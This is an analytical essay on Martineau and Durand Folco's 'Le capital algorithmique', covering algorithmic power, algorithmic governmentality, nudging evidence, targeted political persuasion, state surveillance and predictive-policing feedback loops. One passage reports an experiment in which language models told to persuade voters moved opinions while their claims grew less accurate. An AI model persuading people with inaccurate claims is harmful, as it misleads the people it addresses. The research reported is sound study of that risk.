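# Algorithmic power and domination in Le capital algorithmique, by Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco

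## The book and its theory of power

Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau's *Le capital algorithmique* (2023) is a work of critical theory about artificial intelligence and the economy behind it. Critical theory is the tradition, begun by the Frankfurt School in the 1930s, of studying a society to expose and help end the domination in it. Durand Folco and Martineau argue that over the last fifteen to twenty years capitalism has come to grow by extracting data and developing AI, and that this change has brought a new kind of social power. Martineau teaches at the Liberal Arts College of Concordia University in Montreal and has written a book on time and alienation under capitalism. Durand Folco teaches at the School of Social Innovation of Université Saint-Paul in Ottawa and has written a treatise on municipalism, a politics centred on the city.

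Écosociété, a Montreal publisher, published the French original. Verso publishes David Broder's English translation, *Algorithmic Capital* (Martineau and Durand Folco, 2026), which a German bookseller dates to 13 October 2026. The book has twenty chapters, each with a thesis as its title. In the first, the authors argue against technological determinism (the view that technology follows its own path and society can only adapt) and against what they call the "ethical mirage", the hope that guidelines will keep AI on a good course. Thesis 9 (pp. 195–207) covers the steering of behaviour, and in thesis 19 they set out their own ethics. In *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, a long and mostly hostile review essay, Ouellet (2024) counts 870 notes in the book and quotes the authors' aim of offering a new "grand theory" of the issues of our time.

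### Capitalism as a social order

Martineau and Durand Folco call the new stage of capitalism "algorithmic capital". In *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie* (Berthier 2024), an interview with both of them, Durand Folco explains that firms make money directly from personal data and also use it to train machine-learning systems. He prefers the term to "platform capitalism" and "data capitalism" because those names leave out the second use. In the same interview, Martineau begins the history with Google, which pioneered the business model in the early 2000s, and treats the financial crisis of 2007–08 as the turning point. Investment then shifted, and technology firms overtook banks and extractive companies in profitability and stock-market value. Martineau adds that the model has now spread to farming, manufacturing, finance and retail.

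Ouellet denies that this is a new way of accumulating capital. Ouellet argues that the big technology firms profit from intangible assets such as patents, brands and data, a practice that dates from the rise of the corporation in the early twentieth century, and that they mostly capture value produced by workers in other firms. This disagreement matters a good deal for Marxist economics but less for the theory of power, because Ouellet also traces these firms' profits to their control over access to information and knowledge. A firm with that control can set terms for other people whether economists call its income profit or rent.

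*Le capital algorithmique* treats power as part of capitalism, drawing on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. Fraser describes capitalism as an "institutionalised social order", meaning an economy together with the politics, care work and natural world it depends on. She counts these spheres as part of the system because production could not go on without them. On this view, what software does in courts, homes or elections is part of capitalism, not a side effect to be dealt with separately. Durand Folco and Martineau accordingly define algorithmic capital as at once a logic of accumulation, a form of social relation, a form of social power and an extractive industry. Their definition covers a court that buys risk-scoring software as well as a family that runs its household through a voice assistant.

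It follows that better managers would not solve the problem. Durand Folco (2022), in *Bienvenue au royaume du capital algorithmique*, a magazine article that preceded the book, starts from the hypothesis that the power of the technology giants is neither an accident nor the work of a few power-hungry people. But if every sphere of life belongs to the order, almost any abuse involving software will seem to confirm the theory, and it becomes hard to say what would count against it. Ouellet similarly objects that Martineau and Durand Folco, who call for a "holistic" approach (p. 52), end up with a system on one side and its victims on the other, and lose sight of how particular practices affect the whole in turn.

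### Forms and roots of algorithmic power

Martineau and Durand Folco explain algorithmic power most compactly in their 2024 English summary of the book. A handful of giant firms, they write, hold a large share of economic power and use it to lobby governments. Durand Folco gave Berthier an example that goes beyond lobbying. When Canada passed a law to move some of the platforms' revenue to news media, Meta responded by blocking the sharing of news on its networks, and people resorted to copying and pasting articles. Meta did not need to persuade anyone, because it could withdraw a service the public had come to depend on.

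Knowledge is another source of advantage. Durand Folco and Martineau treat differences in people's understanding of the technology, and in their access to information, as relations of power. They apply this idea to the workplace in *ChatGPT : s'indigne-t-on pour les bonnes raisons ?* (2024), a printed debate by Martin, Mussi and colleagues. They argue there that generative AI gives workers who can use it well, and can pay for the better versions, an advantage over those who cannot, and that the organisations that adopt it come to depend on the firms that make it.

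Martineau and Durand Folco also list surveillance, by which they mean individuals watching one another as well as monitoring by companies, governments and police. Another item is automated discrimination, in which a system learns from data that record past injustice and repeats that injustice. Durand Folco's article mentions poor people who have trouble getting loans and insurance, and hiring software that favours men's CVs, but gives no cases or figures for either. In the interview with Berthier, Martineau adds that people find such treatment harder to resist once it is built into technology.

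The last form of power is the steering of behaviour, which Martineau and Durand Folco discuss using the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's term "algorithmic governmentality". Durand Folco gives the example of a handbag that locks when its owner has spent too much. The claim to have found a *new* form of power rests mainly on this item, because the others have precedents. Railway and oil companies concentrated wealth and lobbied long before computers, police forces also kept files, and the authors describe automated discrimination as entrenching something older.

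They name four roots of algorithmic power: capital accumulation, the technological mediation of social life, alienation, and historical systems of oppression. Durand Folco's article shows how the first of these works. A platform with many users collects more data, which improves its algorithms, which attracts more users; a cooperative or free-software rival has fewer users, so it has less data and a worse product, and people drift back. Successful rivals tend to end up in the giants' hands, as WhatsApp did with Facebook in 2014 and LinkedIn with Microsoft in 2016. (Neither of those was a cooperative, so they illustrate concentration better than they illustrate the fate of non-capitalist alternatives.)

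This mechanism is also the book's best answer to its liberal reviewer. Vultur (2023), in *Jonathan Durand Folco et Jonathan Martineau, Le capital algorithmique*, finds the book instructive but militant, and puts more trust in markets to improve themselves through spontaneous adjustments. If the advantage of size feeds on itself as Durand Folco describes, competition alone will have trouble correcting it, and Vultur does not say which adjustment would correct it.

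Technological mediation means that more and more of social life, including news, work, friendship and even people's self-image, passes through interfaces owned by firms. The owner of an interface can then change the terms for everything that passes through it at once, as Meta did in Canada. Older systems of oppression, especially racism and patriarchy, enter algorithms through the training data.

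Alienation's role in the theory is less clear. Alienation is people's loss of control over their own activity, relations or institutions, which then confront them as an outside force. Martineau and Durand Folco list it among the roots of algorithmic power, but in the same summary they also describe alienation, isolation and dispossession as things that come with the *use* of algorithmic technologies. Both could be true if people who already have little say over their work and institutions hand more of their lives to the platforms and lose more control by doing so. This feedback loop is plausible, but Martineau and Durand Folco do not spell it out in the summary, and their phrase "rooted in and connected to" leaves open how much of the relation is causal.

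### Domination without discrimination

Martineau and Durand Folco's argument depends on distinguishing four terms that are easy to confuse. They or the writers they debate give a short example of each.

- **Exploitation** is the taking of value from other people's work. OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, had Kenyan workers label violent texts for under two dollars an hour so that ChatGPT would avoid producing such material.
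- **Domination** is subjection to a power that one can neither question nor control. In Amazon's warehouses, as Durand Folco describes them, workers receive orders, rewards and penalties from software whose calculations are opaque to them.
- **Discrimination** is worse treatment because of the group one belongs to, as when hiring software puts men's CVs first.
- **Alienation** shows in Eric Martin and Sébastien Mussi's half of the ChatGPT debate, where the two philosophy teachers describe people asking machines to think, judge and decide in their place.

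On page 54, in a passage that Ouellet quotes, Martineau and Durand Folco write that relations of domination "cannot be reduced to a few particular discriminations" against disadvantaged groups. Suppose, for example, that Amazon corrected its warehouse software until workers of every sex and race got the same targets and the same penalties for the same work. That would end the discrimination, but the workers would still take orders from calculations they cannot inspect and have no vote on what the software is for. Paying them well would ease the exploitation without reducing the domination.

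Durand Folco made the same point in 2022 about algorithms in general. Even if they became "inclusive" and kind to the environment, people would still have to ask whether they want to live in a world where software recommends or takes a growing number of economic, social and political decisions. Here Martineau and Durand Folco differ from the AI ethicists they criticise, who take the system as given and ask how to make it fair, transparent or safe. They ask instead who owns it, why anyone built it and who had a say. In an endorsement on Verso's page for their *Algorithmic Capital*, a reader praises this distinction and gives their central thesis as "a theory of algorithms needs a theory of capitalism".

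The separation is clearer in the diagnosis than in the remedies. Durand Folco dismisses declarations on responsible AI as virtuous but without practical effect, yet in the same article calls the European Union's data-protection laws an interesting advance, though one that stays within a regulated algorithmic capitalism. Durand Folco also proposed red lines to Berthier, under which decisions that heavily affect people's lives, or that nobody can explain, should stay with human beings. Many AI ethicists would agree with that, but they need not accept the further claim that such rules leave the main problem unsolved as long as private firms own the infrastructure.

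Ouellet accepts the sentence on page 54 but doubts that Martineau and Durand Folco live up to it. In Ouellet's reading, they mostly deplore the individual's loss of autonomy and neglect society's loss of the capacity to shape its own institutions. Martineau at least partly weakens this criticism in the interview, where he raises questions about collective power. He asks who decides which behaviours count as desirable, and whether that decision is under democratic control.

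### Is the technology neutral?

More seriously, Ouellet objects that the book's account of AI amounts to treating technology as neutral, a tool that is good or bad according to who uses it. Ouellet quotes page 37, where Martineau and Durand Folco write that the problem "is not AI in itself" but the capitalist social relation that envelops it and determines much of its trajectory. Treating technology as neutral would be awkward for critical theorists, since they accuse liberal ethicists of doing the same.

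Ouellet's argument against neutrality is historical. AI descends from cybernetics, the science of control and communication that grew out of the Second World War. The American military and its suppliers funded much of that work, and Ouellet holds that they wanted a technocratic way of regulating society while socialism was gaining ground abroad. Ouellet argues that these purposes shaped the technology's design. Older science looked for causes, whereas a neural network finds correlations in a mass of data so that its owner can act on the effects. Ouellet concludes that AI is a specifically capitalist technology and would remain one under a different owner.

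The charge does not quite hold as a reading of page 37. If capitalist relations determine a good part of AI's trajectory, they influence what engineers build as well as what customers do with it, and a technology shaped this way is not neutral. Durand Folco also told Berthier that AI algorithms "are not neutral". Between seeing technology as a neutral tool and seeing it as an irredeemable machine, one can hold that it is shaped by the society that made it but still open to redesign. Ouellet's own classification of theories, borrowed from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, includes a similar view, that the apparent autonomy of technology expresses the social relations of capitalism. Even Martin and Mussi want to unplug the capitalist machines in order to imagine a democratic technology.

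Still, Martineau and Durand Folco's explanation of why algorithms are not neutral is thinner than Ouellet's. Durand Folco tells Berthier that they are not neutral because people produced the training data under unjust conditions. Clean data would answer that objection but not Ouellet's. Their proposals are also divided on whether the technology itself is a problem. They call for "technosobriety", a collective decision to shrink the digital sphere, partly because of the energy and materials it consumes, and a change of owner would not end that consumption. But Durand Folco also says that a post-capitalist society would need AI in certain contexts, with democratic debate to determine its use, which comes close to treating AI as a neutral tool. The 2022 article similarly allows for economic planning with a modest and well-targeted use of algorithms.

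Ouellet's history does not settle the matter either. Early military funding and anti-socialist aims do not prove that the technology serves those aims now. Proving that would require identifying something in how it works that would persist under any owner. Ouellet's best candidate is prediction from correlations. A democratically owned planning system that forecast people's behaviour, and acted on the forecast without asking for their reasons, would raise much the same worry as a commercial one. Durand Folco and Martineau's answer, that the public should decide where such systems belong, is reasonable but leaves open how this kind of prediction affects the people subjected to it.

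## How algorithms steer behaviour: Rouvroy's concept and the book's version

Antoinette Rouvroy, of the University of Namur in Belgium, developed the concept of algorithmic governmentality with the philosopher Thomas Berns. "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for the methods and habits of thought by which authorities guide what people do. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) apply it to a way of governing that automatically collects, combines and analyses huge amounts of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. Most importantly, while a court punishes a theft that has happened, this kind of government tries to change what people are about to do, if possible before they have thought about it.

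### From data to behaviour

Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages, beginning with the mass collection of data. Governments gather data for security and budgeting, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, while people post a good deal about themselves. Most of it is stored by default, before anyone knows how it will be used. People tend to leave these traces behind rather than hand them over, and a single purchase or journey seems too trivial to protect. Consent means little at this stage because people cannot meaningfully agree to a use that has not been decided.

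Software then searches the data for correlations. A traditional statistician starts from a hypothesis, for example that young drivers have more accidents, and checks it against the figures. Machine learning draws its hypotheses from the data, so an insurer might discover that some mix of shopping habits and phone use is correlated with accidents, even if it never suspected the link and can't explain it. Rouvroy and Berns want people to keep doubting correlations, though they don't object to correlations in themselves, and they think politics is partly a refusal to act on correlations alone. They point out that if insurers could price each customer's exact risk from moment to moment, insurance would no longer serve its purpose of sharing risk among customers.

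The final stage, action on behaviour, relies on profiles, the sets of probable traits that software assigns to people from correlations in many other people's data. People usually know the facts about themselves that go into a profile, but they cannot see the profile or what a bank infers from it. Everyone who matches a profile gets the same prediction, whatever else is true of their lives, as Rouvroy and Berns pointed out in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010). A bank or an agency can use the prediction to refuse a loan or set a price. It can also change the person's surroundings so that disobedience becomes unlikely without anyone forbidding it, as with Durand Folco's self-locking handbag.

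In practice the stages overlap. A customer's reaction to an offer becomes new data, which changes the profile and then the next offer.

### Power without a norm

Rouvroy and Berns call this power "a-normative", even though it regulates conduct, partly because data mining needs no average. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet treated the "average man" as an ideal as well as a description, and an administration that thinks this way can measure people against the average and push them towards it. Data mining instead places each person in a shifting web of correlations, and it is meant to prevent the unpredictable, whether or not the person is unusual. The system seems to treat everyone alike, "the Sikh and the Icelander" in their example, which helps its supporters present it as fairer than human judgement.

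The label also concerns public argument. Rouvroy and Berns adopt the idea of Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, that official figures depend on conventions for treating different cases as equivalent. An unemployment rate, for instance, depends on who counts as unemployed, and citizens can dispute that. Correlations from data mining seem to come straight from reality, with no convention to dispute. In a later interview, *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) goes further and describes the resulting norms as undetectable and indisputable.

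This overstates the case. Software cannot learn to detect fraud until someone has decided what counts as fraud, and an airline's pricing system needs a goal, such as revenue. Those decisions are conventions in Desrosières's sense, and people could argue about them if they knew about them. So the norm still exists, but the public doesn't see it. Rouvroy and Berns partly allow for this, since they bracket the "a" in "(a)normative" when they define the concept and accept that designers' intentions and clients' demands shape these systems. Their better point is that collecting data first and finding uses for it later makes the purposes hard to see.

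Rouvroy and Berns place algorithmic governmentality within what Foucault called the security apparatus. In Foucault's scheme, law forbids, discipline prescribes, and security lets people and goods circulate while adjusting the conditions around them to limit unwanted results. A planner who redesigns a junction to reduce accidents, instead of posting a policeman there, governs in this way. Rouvroy and Berns add that power now acts on people through their profiles (potential fraudster, promising pupil) more than through their bodies or their conscience. In their view, power no longer mainly addresses people through their capacity to understand and choose. People still have that capacity, and Rouvroy and Berns expressly deny that anyone is reducible to data or wholly controlled by devices. In 2010 they had called algorithmic governmentality "incommensurable" with the arts of government that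 Foucault described, including liberalism. Their later version, in which it extends one of Foucault's own models, is easier to defend.

They also explain why mistakes rarely discredit such a system. When a prediction fails, the failure goes back into the data and improves the model, so a failure that would have caused a crisis for an older theory leads only to a routine update. In searches for fraudsters or terrorists, the operators care most about not missing a real case, so they accept the flagging of innocent people as a normal part of screening.

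The first part of this explanation holds only when the failure leaves a record. A bank that wrongly turns down a borrower never finds out that the borrower would have repaid, so the error stays in the model. This is arguably worse than what Rouvroy and Berns describe, because the bank may take the absence of visible errors as proof that its model works.

### The flight to Pisa

Rouvroy and Berns illustrate the process with an air fare. Suppose you look up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days, and an airline's website offers it for 180 euros. You find this a little expensive and search elsewhere without success. When you return to the first site half an hour later, the price is 230 euros. The software has used your searches and departure date to profile you as a "captive traveller", someone who really needs the ticket. The increase also alarms you by suggesting that the price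 will keep climbing, so you buy at once. On another computer with a different IP address, you would have seen 180 euros again.

They do not name the airline and introduce the figures with "let's say", so the story is an illustration of a mechanism, not a measurement of any airline's prices. They conclude from it that the seller wants to provoke a reflex purchase before the buyer has formed or expressed a desire. On this view, what marketers call personalisation is a very fine segmentation of the market, which fits customers' desires to the product rather than the reverse.

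The example contains two mechanisms, however, and only the alarm relies on a reflex. The other is the airline's advantage in information. The airline can charge an extra 50 euros because it knows how badly the traveller needs the seat, while the traveller does not know what other people are paying. Reflection does not remove this advantage, so a traveller who has to be in Pisa on Friday may think the matter over calmly and still pay 230 euros. Alarms of this sort are meant to bypass reflection, but experiments are needed to show whether they work.

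### What Martineau and Durand Folco make of it

Durand Folco and Martineau take up algorithmic governmentality in thesis 9. Their English summary defines it as a power to "direct, orient, nudge behaviors" through access to information, algorithmic technologies and control over information environments. They credit the term to Rouvroy and the legal scholar Karen Yeung, but Yeung's own term is "algorithmic regulation", the regulation of behaviour through algorithmic decision systems. The difference matters because the word "regulation" raises the question of who the regulator is and what they want, which Rouvroy and Berns think the technology obscures.

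Martineau explained the mechanism to Berthier mainly through the work of Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He says a company analyses masses of data, then rewards the behaviour it wants and attaches small penalties to the rest, without using force or direct constraint. Zuboff calls this power "instrumentarian" to distinguish it from totalitarianism. Valluy (2022) interprets it as reducing people to animals that others observe and manipulate to optimise their behaviour. Martineau similarly says the aim is to get people to *do* things, not to tell them what to think. Durand Folco and Martineau take this account of behavioural control from Zuboff, whom they class among the non-Marxist critics, and make it one part of a theory of capital.

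Martineau's main example is car insurance. Insurers are testing sensors that record whether a driver keeps to the speed limit and brakes at stop signs. Careful drivers get a good score and a cheaper policy. The insurer can also raise the premium in real time when a driver runs a red light, or stop the car from starting when the premium is unpaid. Martineau adds that insurers present this as a benefit to the customer, though they adopt it primarily to make their services more profitable.

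This is quite different from the flight to Pisa. The driver knows the rule about red lights, knows the sensor is there and can work out what an offence will cost. The insurer appeals to the capacities that Rouvroy and Berns say algorithmic power bypasses, and the norm it enforces is the highway code. Preventing the car from starting is not a nudge, since a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise. So Martineau uses "algorithmic governmentality" more broadly than Rouvroy and Berns do, and includes old-fashioned fines that a private company can now impose instantly and without a hearing. That change is troubling, but we can explain it without a theory in which power bypasses the subject.

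Martineau's approach usefully brings purposes back into view. Rouvroy and Berns mention private interests, and they complain that firms capture attention for profit at the expense of democratic debate, but their analysis centres on how the subject disappears. Martineau asks who decides which behaviours are desirable. His question covers both whether a behaviour is wanted because it benefits society or because it is profitable, and whether the choice is under democratic control. A behaviour could benefit society without being democratically chosen. His example is the Covid pandemic, when expert committees rather than elected representatives chose the precautions.

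Covid rules illustrate the democratic problem, but they are a poor example of algorithmic power because governments announced them in plain language and people argued about them at length. Flight pricing has no announced rule to argue about. If Rouvroy and Berns are even partly right about hidden norms, democratic control would have to begin with disclosure of what each system is designed to achieve, and could then extend to setting its goals. People could not vote on the thousands of shifting correlations inside it.

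### Does nudging work?

Both versions assume that data-driven steering changes what people do. The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary nudges, such as making an option the default or placing healthy food within easy reach. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which a data correction later lowered to 0.43. With an effect of that size, about two-thirds of the people who received a nudge would score above the average of those who did not, compared with half if nudges had no effect.

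Researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures (publication bias), so a review of published studies will tend to exaggerate the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a set of statistical models. Some estimate how likely different kinds of results are to be published, and others check whether the less precise studies report suspiciously large effects. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11. For finance, the domain closest to buying things online, the estimate was zero.

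Their title claims more than their results show. The main analysis found the data about equally compatible with a small average effect and with none, and Maier and colleagues grant that some nudges may work, because the effects vary so much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) develops this last point. It argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around it, which implies that unpublished studies contain many harmful or backfiring nudges. If most nudges instead did little and a few did a lot, the published record would look much the same. Even under Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

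Wider reviews also point to small effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of randomised trials, covering incentives (the insurer's method) as well as nudges. It found an effect size of 0.063 after correcting for bias. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review article on self-regulation, nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points in trials run by two government nudge units, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

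These numbers are discouraging for a government that wants one leaflet to change a nation's diet, but a platform is in a better position. It can test a thousand variations on its users and keep the few that work, so it can exploit the unevenness that frustrates researchers. Scale also helps, since a change of 1.4 percentage points among 100 million users means 1.4 million people acting differently. And because the platform owns the interface, it can rearrange the options themselves, as defaults do. In the correction by Maier and colleagues, nudges of this kind had a larger estimated effect (0.12) than information or reminders, though the interval still includes zero. This suggests that platforms' power, where it exists, is over total behaviour and is weak over any given person. It doesn't prove that platforms steer people effectively, since almost all the evidence comes from elsewhere.

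The idea of the reflex holds up less well. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were deciding automatically or deliberately, or whether they knew about the nudge. The traveller to Pisa already wanted to fly there. A company that can hurry people towards things they want has some power over them, but much less than one that can make them want something new.

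### Targeted voters

Martineau makes his boldest claim about elections. He told Berthier that campaigners can use psychological profiles and people's reactions to political content to find voters worth mobilising. In the American election of 2016, he says, this meant sending extremely negative messages about Hillary Clinton, more to get people who might have stayed at home to cast a protest vote than to change anyone's mind. Many small interventions can together tip a close result, and in his view the same thing happened with Brexit.

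The best recent experiments on tailored persuasion give little support to the idea that its effect depends mainly on personal data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. In the treatment group, the model tried to persuade the participant of a set position, and everyone rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on such material plus nine further details, including age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added as much as one point.

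The conversations themselves had a substantial effect. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A stream of information that looked relevant worked best, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Rouvroy and Berns would not have predicted this, since the models addressed people as capable of weighing reasons, even if many of the reasons were bad.

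Another result fits their theory better. Hackenburg and colleagues used some 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's belief. At each turn, this model chose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but well under one point for commercial ones. The software anticipates a reaction and acts on it in advance, much as in the 2013 definition. But most of its advantage came from information about how people in general respond, and rather little from information about the person in the conversation.

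These experiments are limited evidence about 2016. They used nine details about each person, far fewer than a platform holds, and the participants were paid volunteers who chatted for nine minutes, not voters scrolling past an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments stopped at GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which newer models have since overtaken, and made no direct comparison with real campaigning. Most importantly, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, whereas Martineau's claim is about turnout. A message could get someone to vote without changing their opinion of Clinton.

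So the claim about 2016 remains possible, especially as fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the presidency. The claim is harder to support for Brexit, because Leave won by about 1.27 million votes and a targeted campaign would have needed a much larger effect to change the outcome. In both cases, Martineau describes what campaigners were trying to do and infers that it worked. To show that it did, someone would have to compare turnout among people who received the messages with turnout among similar people who did not.

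## Surveillance, automated decisions and the shared interest of state and capital

Governments use many of the same tools as the companies that try to steer customers and voters. Durand Folco and Martineau write in their English summary that the spread of algorithms through state apparatuses, public administration and the courts consolidates "a commonality of interest between state and capital in the accumulation of algorithmic power". They mean that officials and technology firms both gain when more of social life passes through systems that collect data and make predictions.

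### Shared interest, dependence or fusion

The shared interest of state and capital could mean several things. If the two only share an interest, each gains from the spread of algorithms, but they can still fight over prices, profits and control. If they depend on each other, the state cannot run its services without the firms' technology, and the firms cannot make their profits without public contracts and favourable laws. If they have fused, the same people give the orders in both, and neither can refuse the other anything.

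The authors' wording supports only the claim that state and capital share an interest. Durand Folco (2026) uses similar language in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, describing an "alignment of interests" between the technology oligarchy and Donald Trump's movement. This alignment became visible when the heads of Meta, Amazon and Alphabet attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 alongside Elon Musk. He uses the word "fusion" for an ideal of the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace states with small territories run as sovereign corporations. Durand Folco adds that the article interprets documents and ideas and is not an empirical study, so it can't establish how far the alignment goes.

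Other writers go further. An article in Contretemps, a French Marxist review, describes the inauguration as staging a fusion between political power and the American technology giants. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* (2026) calls for a digital democracy to counter "the fusion of big business and big power". But staging a fusion does not mean that it has happened. The closest example in Durand Folco's article is Starbase, a Texas village of about 300 people, most of them employees of Musk's company SpaceX, which voted in May 2025 to become a municipality. Musk also ran the federal Department of Government Efficiency while he owned several large companies, but he left after about four months.

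The claim that state and capital depend on each other is better supported. In CIRIEC's *Numérique, action publique et démocratie* (2025), Verdier and Henry warn that states' dependence on a few dominant technology companies has raised fears of losing the political power to decide a common future. Ouellet describes how companies have depended on the state. The military spending that funded early AI also paid for ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet, and the American Bayh-Dole Act later allowed the patenting of publicly funded research. If Ouellet is right, state and capital had a common interest in this technology decades before "algorithmic capital" emerged. The word "consolidates" is compatible with that history, but a common interest that already existed is weak evidence for a new stage of capitalism.

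Martineau and Durand Folco may be claiming more than a shared interest between state and capital. According to Vultur, they describe the rise of algorithmic capital as an instrument of American imperialism, with Silicon Valley as its spearhead. Vultur calls this contestable speculation. A shared interest is not enough to support the claim, which also needs evidence that the companies serve American policy even when it costs them money.

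### What each side gains

Durand Folco's 2022 article gives the pandemic as an example of how surveillance can benefit both the state and capital. Governments used tracing apps, drones and patrol robots to limit infection, while lockdowns moved work and school onto commercial video platforms. Durand Folco expected much of this activity to stay online afterwards. Public authorities gained new ways to track people's movements, and companies gained users and data, without any need to conspire.

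Street cameras are a more lasting case. In *A Panopticon for All*, a review of Félix Tréguer's book *Technopolice*, Le Mauff (2026) observes that video surveillance is now widespread in the public spaces of democracies and that algorithms increasingly analyse the images. An earlier French review in La Vie des idées (2025) explains that so many organisations take part in these "Safe City" projects, with state support, that even local politicians who had opposed video surveillance end up adopting the tools. Their interest in the system seems to come after they join it, so the shared interest is partly a result of the technology's spread, as Durand Folco and Martineau's sentence implies.

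The same can happen in ordinary administration. A "platform state" is a government that runs its services on shared digital systems and data. Once benefits, taxes and health records run on one system, officials can see more of each citizen's life. Changing suppliers also becomes expensive, which strengthens the current supplier's position in the next negotiation. Ouellet sees the platform state as the culmination of neoliberal management, whereas *Le capital algorithmique* (p. 208) describes algorithmic logic as the successor to that management.

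However, a public body can buy such a system without wanting more power. Durand Folco told Berthier that organisations generally use AI to save time and staff, and Martineau attributes police forces' use of it partly to austerity. A police chief with a shrinking budget wants cheaper patrols. The force may accumulate algorithmic power as a result, but "interest" then describes the outcome more than anyone's motive, and a larger budget might weaken that interest.

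### Predictive policing as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Martineau says that police in the United States, Canada and several European countries use algorithms to predict where crime will happen and who will commit it. The software learns from past arrests and court records, which reflect a history of racism. It therefore directs more surveillance at Black Americans or Indigenous Canadians and the places where they live. Martineau calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because officers find more crime where they look more closely, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction.

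Suppose the residents of two districts, North and South, commit the same number of offences, but past policing has left 60 offences on record in North and 40 in South. If the police divide their patrols in proportion to these records, North gets 60% of the patrols, which record 60 of the next 100 offences. The totals become 120 and 80, so the split is still 60:40. The loop preserves the original bias without increasing it, and people in North face one and a half times as many arrests for the same conduct.

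Now suppose the police send every patrol to the district with the longer record, and the patrols record 100 new offences a round. After one round North has 160 offences on record to South's 40, or 80% of the total. After two rounds it has 260 to 40, or about 87%. South's figure stays at 40 whatever its residents do, because no officers are there to record offences. Both versions start with equally biased records, so the difference comes entirely from the rule for allocating patrols.

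*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send an officer, and if the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When the true crime rates are equal, a district's long-run share of the balls is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If North starts with 60 balls and the other district with 40, the paper's formula gives North a long-run share that averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. Further patrols don't correct the records to show that the two districts have equal crime rates.

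If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, but the shift is very slow. If both districts start with equal records, the second district's total of recorded crimes would have to grow about 86-fold before it made up 60% of the combined total. Patrols can concentrate much faster when police go straight to the top-ranked areas, as they did with PredPol, the American program that Ensign and colleagues examined. PredPol's designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of another in the same area. The program looked neutral because it used no data on race.

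Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. In the invented example, if residents of each district also reported 50 offences a round, North's share would level off at 75% instead of climbing towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues also find that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, and show that police could prevent it by adjusting the data they feed into the software. Martineau's account therefore fits drug offences, which officers mostly discover themselves, better than burglaries, which victims report.

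In the best-known test, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's method on police records of drug use in Oakland, California. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts that these records clustered in mostly Black neighbourhoods, while survey data showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city. PredPol's method picked out the same neighbourhoods as the police records did as hotspots.

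A newer simulation study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), used Baltimore crime data from 2019 and 2020 to compare PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends patrols to places with many recent crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops over 300 simulated days. PredPol's bias grew faster, but on average PredPol was fairer and more accurate. When the researchers used all crime records, patrols drifted mostly towards White neighbourhoods, especially downtown. In these simulations, then, whom the loop harms depends on the city and the crimes on record. Neither simulation measured what officers on actual patrols did.

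Los Angeles, an early user of predictive policing, dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company behind it closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictions that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, though police may still predict where crime will happen. Meanwhile, the video analysis that Le Mauff describes is spreading, and it can produce a similar loop if the police put cameras where they have made the most arrests.

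### Officials who stamp the machine's decision

Durand Folco's main example of an automated public decision is parole. He told Berthier that some American authorities tested systems that use a prisoner's past behaviour and social profile to estimate the risk of release. He says that biased training data made Black prisoners less likely to get parole, but he gives no figures. Ensign and colleagues point out that only prisoners who are released can show whether they reoffend, so a mistaken refusal goes undetected, as it does when a bank turns down a good borrower.

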